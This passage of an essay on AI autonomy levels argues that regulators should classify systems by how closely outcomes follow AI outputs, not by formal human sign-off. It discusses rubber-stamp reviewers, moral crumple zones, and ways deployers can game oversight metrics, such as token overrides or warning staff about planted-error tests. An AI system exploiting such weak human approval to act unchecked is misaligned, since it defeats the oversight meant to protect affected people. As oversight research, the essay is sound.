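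Liability is harder to place. A court can more easily establish who had the right to approve a refusal than who influenced it. But there is little reason to blame a person who had no real chance to decide otherwise.

### Rare vetoes and answerable people

An approver who almost never rejects a proposal may still prevent most of the harm. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 payments, of which ten are wrong. Nine of these would lose £100 each, and the tenth £1 million. An approver who stops only the tenth lets through 90% of the errors but prevents 99.9% of the loss. A yield rate that counts all errors equally would greatly understate this approver's effect.

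A deployer can avoid this mistake by reporting the yield rate separately for the most serious errors. The example also assumes that approvers notice those errors, but most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. People may do better if they are asked to approve fewer actions, and only those that matter. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends requiring human approval for irreversible steps rather than routine ones. It examined a public collection of "loops", which are specifications that keep a coding agent working without step-by-step prompts. Of these loops, 36% included human approval, mainly for destructive or financial actions and those affecting live systems or outside parties. The specifications don't show how many errors the approvers catch.

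Sign-off is also meant to make someone answerable. An applicant can ask a named clerk to explain a refusal, and a clerk who expects to be asked may read the file more carefully. This would be a good reason to require a signature even if a signature were no evidence of influence over the decision.

However, the person who signs may take the blame for other people's decisions. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who had limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

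One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had to infer the water level from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining backup pumps. News reports blamed human error, although managers had ignored recurring problems with the filters where the trouble began.

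Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who responded to a stall by raising the nose instead of lowering it. Airbus knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. American news outlets focused on the pilots' mistakes.

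Elish connects such blame to the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot meets the standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. When the handover goes wrong, no certificate covers the failure, and only the pilot is left to blame. An autonomy level based on sign-off has the same gap, because it records that the software waited for the clerk to sign off, so a bad refusal looks like the clerk's mistake.

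Elish's examples do not prove that signatures usually misplace blame. The operators and pilots did make serious mistakes, and a few famous accidents cannot show how common the pattern is. Elish also describes a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame fell on its software and manufacturer instead of the technicians. By the time the press reported the accidents, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault.

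*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) offers a test for telling an accountable official from a person in a moral crumple zone. Both have reason to fear punishment, but only the accountable official has room to use discretion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a reviewer who would probably fail this test. The reviewer checked 300 of an agent's proposals a day, or one every 96 seconds in an eight-hour day, and approved a set of account freezes. On the paper's analysis, the organisation still answers for the freezes, and the reviewer's approvals are evidence that its oversight design failed. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that when agents pass work to other agents, frequent verification requests can similarly lead an overseer to approve them without much thought.

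People who sign without a real choice may not even feel responsible. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched a simulated delivery drone run into ten critical situations. Each time, the screen listed six possible actions. Depending on the participant's group, an AI system left all six available or disabled all but four, two or one as unsafe. Participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Those with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than the other groups did, and there was no significant difference between having two, four or six.

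The participants were laypeople in a simulation, and the study measured how responsible they felt rather than their actual responsibility. The result also suggests that feeling responsible is a poor sign of influence. The clerk in version (b), who can only confirm the refusal or grant the loan, might feel fully responsible while confirming nearly every refusal.

Organisations can keep someone answerable for a system without classifying its autonomy as low. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a named party answers for outcomes at every level, including full autonomy. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) holds that the person on whose behalf an agent acts remains morally answerable whether or not anyone carried out the formal steps of oversight. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) would place responsibility on the people who configure the agent, and favours strict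 liability, meaning liability without proof of fault. Shifting responsibility to them would protect the clerk, but it could also excuse a reviewer who had plenty of time to look and did not.

These objections don't refute premise 2, which is only that a signature is an unreliable guide to whose judgement produced the outcome. A signature can still be worth requiring because it allows for the rare veto or puts a named person on record.

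### Observing coupling in a workplace

Part of premise 3 is close to true by definition, but coupling can be loose for reasons other than a person's judgement. An automated check that blocks most of an agent's dangerous commands loosens the coupling between proposal and action without involving anyone. To serve premise 1, whoever classifies a workflow has to treat all its AI components as one system and then ask what people change.

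Another difficulty is that coupling varies between workplaces that use the same product. Hsu and colleagues accept this and assign each tier to a particular deployment, identified by details such as the model version, tools, permissions and accountable owner. A vendor's own rating is not enough. Two lenders with the same scoring software could therefore be at different tiers, which is reasonable if their clerks behave differently. The drawback is that neither the vendor nor the lender can know the tier before the sale.

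A vendor can still give an estimate by publishing the results of a planted-error test, like the one a provider could use to show compliance with Article 14. A lender would rely on this estimate until it had its own evidence. Hsu and colleagues similarly allow a vendor's assessment to form part of the evidence for a deployment, but not to replace the rest.

Coupling also changes over time as reviewers tire, gain experience or learn to trust the software. In Hsu and colleagues' examples, a rating lasts one month, or until a material change in the model, tools or controls. Doubling the clerks' workload might not count as such a change, so a lender might discover the effect only at the monthly renewal. Frequent renewal also makes coupling hard to measure well. At the rate used in the airport tests, a clerk who handled 20 files a day would see only about 12 planted errors in a month.

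Deployers might also game the measure with token overrides. A manager at lender B, which logged 40 overrides per 1,000 applications, could tell the clerk to reverse 40 more decisions, chosen at random from those on which clerk and software agree. This would double the override rate to 8% without helping the 360 applicants whose outcomes the software had changed, and 40 others would get a decision that nobody thought was right.

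The indicators that Hsu and colleagues take from approval logs, such as rejection rates, edit rates and approval times, can all be manipulated in this way. They can also make a good reviewer, such as lender A's clerk, seem to approve reflexively.

Planted errors are harder to game because the clerk does not know which recommendations are false. Hsu and colleagues propose them too, with software that intercepts a false proposal before it can take effect. But a manager could warn staff that a test is coming. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that firms have an incentive to rate themselves favourably, and that nobody has validated the thresholds for separating careful from reflexive approval. They also say it is still unknown whether such tests predict how reviewers respond to unusual cases in real work. Premise 3 is therefore credible for a well-designed test run by someone independent, but much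 less so for a deployer's own override log.

### Duties that depend on the level

High autonomy does not always mean high risk. Hsu and colleagues' top tier, T4, covers agents that act without real-time approval, such as software that declines a card payment within milliseconds. They argue that a T4 agent with firm limits and a tested way to fail safely may be safer than a T3 agent that depends on an inattentive supervisor. Feng and colleagues point out that users can make results worse if the information is too complex for them to follow. In the drone experiment, accuracy improved only in the group with a single available action. The experiment's design largely guaranteed this result, because the simulated AI always left the correct action available, but it shows that leaving people a choice can reduce accuracy when the AI is very reliable.

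A law that imposed more duties as coupling tightened could therefore do harm. A bank that wanted fewer duties might tell its reviewers to overrule more outputs, whether or not those outputs were wrong. It might also replace a good automated check with tired reviewers. Either change would give people more influence and could make the decisions worse.

Premise 4 is more plausible if the level determines what kind of duty applies, while the stakes determine how strict it is. At lender B, where outcomes mostly follow the software when clerk and software disagree, the most useful duties are to test the software for errors, limit what it can do, and offer a quick remedy to the people it harms. At lender A, where the clerk seldom yields, it matters more that the clerk has training, time and independent information. If the level were based on sign-off, both lenders would have the same kind of duty.

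The stakes of an action need a separate measure. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes by how reversible and consequential they are. Judging by the action alone, they consider a fully autonomous agent that only reads data less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that checks whether an action is reversible and how much damage it could do, then blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. That person sees fewer requests, and a larger share of them deserve attention.

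Legal certainty is harder to secure under a coupling test. A lender has to know its duties before it refuses its first applicant. The EU AI Act makes this possible because it classifies credit scoring as high-risk based on its purpose. With a coupling test, a lender might learn after six months that its system had been in the wrong class from the start, even though nobody had changed the software.

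Lawmakers could reduce the problem by setting a provisional level from features that anyone can see in advance, such as whether the clerk sees the output before judging the case, which choice requires a written justification, and how long the clerk has for each file. Later measurements would change only future duties. The provisional level would sometimes be wrong, but a lender could plan around it. A sign-off test is equally predictable, but a lender can satisfy it just by making the clerk click to approve.

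Premise 4 has the least evidence. To test it, a regulator would have to compare firms whose duties depend on coupling with firms whose duties depend on sign-off, and see which group's customers are harmed less. Hsu and colleagues' proposal is still at an earlier stage, in which firms would compile ratings for real deployments.

### Five cases under both criteria

The table applies the two criteria to five cases. In the credit-score case, the score feeds version (b) of the refusal queue at a lender like B, where the clerk nearly always defers to it. The fraud flag suspends an account at once, and staff look at it only if the customer complains. The clinician has already chosen a treatment and can ignore the software's suggestion.

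| Case | Level by formal authority | Level by coupling | Do they agree? | Rule that would follow from coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | Low | High | No | Treat refusals as automated, test the score, and offer a fresh review |
| Fraud flag that suspends an account | High | High | Yes | Limit the length of suspensions and review them quickly |
| Clinical suggestion | Low | Low to medium | Mostly | Keep the low level, but retest clinicians with wrong suggestions |
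| Coding agent with prompts | Low | High for dangerous commands | No | Do not count the prompts as a safeguard unless users catch planted commands |
| Same agent without prompts | High | High | Yes | Restrict irreversible commands and add an automated check |

Classifying by formal authority and classifying by coupling give different results for the credit score and the coding agent with approval prompts. In both cases a person must approve each action but usually accepts what the software proposes. A rule based on formal authority would allow weaker safeguards for these two systems than for the fraud flag, while a rule based on coupling would not. Under the coupling rule, the coding agent would keep its high autonomy level only for users who behave like Anthropic's testers. A developer who reads every command could show that the level should be lower.

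The fraud flag could easily become one of the disputed cases. If the bank hired someone to approve 300 suspensions a day, the system's autonomy level would drop from high to low when classified by formal authority, but might hardly change when classified by coupling.

The last row counts any automated check as part of the AI system, which fits premise 1 better than counting it as part of the surrounding workflow. If the check counted as part of the workflow, it would lower the coupling and the two criteria would disagree. The deployer should still get credit for the check, but in the risk assessment instead of the autonomy level.

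The clinical case shows a tension between premises 1 and 4. In the knee-scan experiment, clinicians yielded far more readily to the AI when it was right than when it was wrong. Premise 1 concerns how far outcomes depend on the system, so both kinds of yielding count, and the system's influence looks large. A regulator worried about harm would care mainly about yielding to wrong answers. Anyone writing a rule based on coupling therefore has to specify which outputs count. For deciding on safeguards, the better measure is how often people yield to wrong outputs, but this can be known only where someone can establish the right answer. Lenders seldom can do this for applicants they refuse.

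### Replacement, second label or presumption

Regulators and companies could replace formal levels with levels based on coupling. Each system would have a single level, and nobody could lower it just by adding a signature. But the level would no longer show whether the system can act without a person. If the clerk always confirms the letters in version (b) and never stops one in version (c), both versions have the same coupling, although only version (c) would keep refusing people while the clerk was away. A new product would also have no level until someone used it.

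Even Hsu and colleagues do not go this far. They define their tiers by formal roles, then check the approvals at T2 against behaviour. A system moves up from T2 to T3 if its approvals are reflexive, but they do not describe lowering the tier of an agent that needs no approval and has an unusually attentive supervisor.

Coupling could instead be a second label beside the formal level. A lender might state that a clerk approves every refusal, and that clerks accepted 70% of planted errors in the latest test. Designers and courts would still have the formal information they need. Separate labels have precedents. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* rates an agent's operational reach on its own scale, and Hsu and colleagues add six "modifiers" to each tier, including how sensitive the data is and how reversible the actions are.

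A second label would not settle which of the two labels determines a system's legal duties. It would also be useful only if someone published unflattering results. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the US securities filings of the companies involved, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. This evidence is indirect, because securities law requires companies to disclose only what matters to investors. But a voluntary label would put even less pressure on a company to report bad news.

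The remaining option is for the law to presume tight coupling whenever a system recommends a particular outcome in a serious matter such as a loan. The deployer could accept the duties that follow, or rebut the presumption with evidence that its reviewers exercise their own judgement. The lender would know its position in advance, which answers most of the objection about legal certainty. The burden of proof would also fall on the party that holds the records, as it did when the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber. Hsu and colleagues similarly treat a claim without evidence as "unprofiled", and the firm must then fix the problem, suspend the agent's work or formally accept a high risk.

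A presumption would also discourage employers from exempting themselves, as they do in New York, because the duties would still apply if they said nothing. But a small lender with careful clerks might be unable to afford a good test, and would then have duties meant for lenders whose clerks defer to the software. Regulators would have to set a pass mark, and deployers would look for the test that gave them the best results. The presumption would also need to cover all recommendations of a given kind, because otherwise deployers could dispute whether it applied to them.

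Of the three options, the presumption suits legal duties best, because it can apply before anyone has taken measurements and evidence can still change the result. A second label is better for informing customers and for a company's own records, where it helps to know both formal roles and actual influence. Replacement is hard to justify except within a single organisation that regularly measures its reviewers and already knows where its gates are.

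A lender could rebut the presumption most easily by adopting version (a), in which the clerk records a decision before seeing the score, because the log would then contain the evidence. At lender A, a clerk who handles 20 files a day would get through 1,000 in 50 working days and disagree with the software on about 44 of them. If the clerk yielded in four of those cases, the true yield rate would very probably be below 25%. Version (a) would also give the applicant with the irregular income her best chance of a loan.
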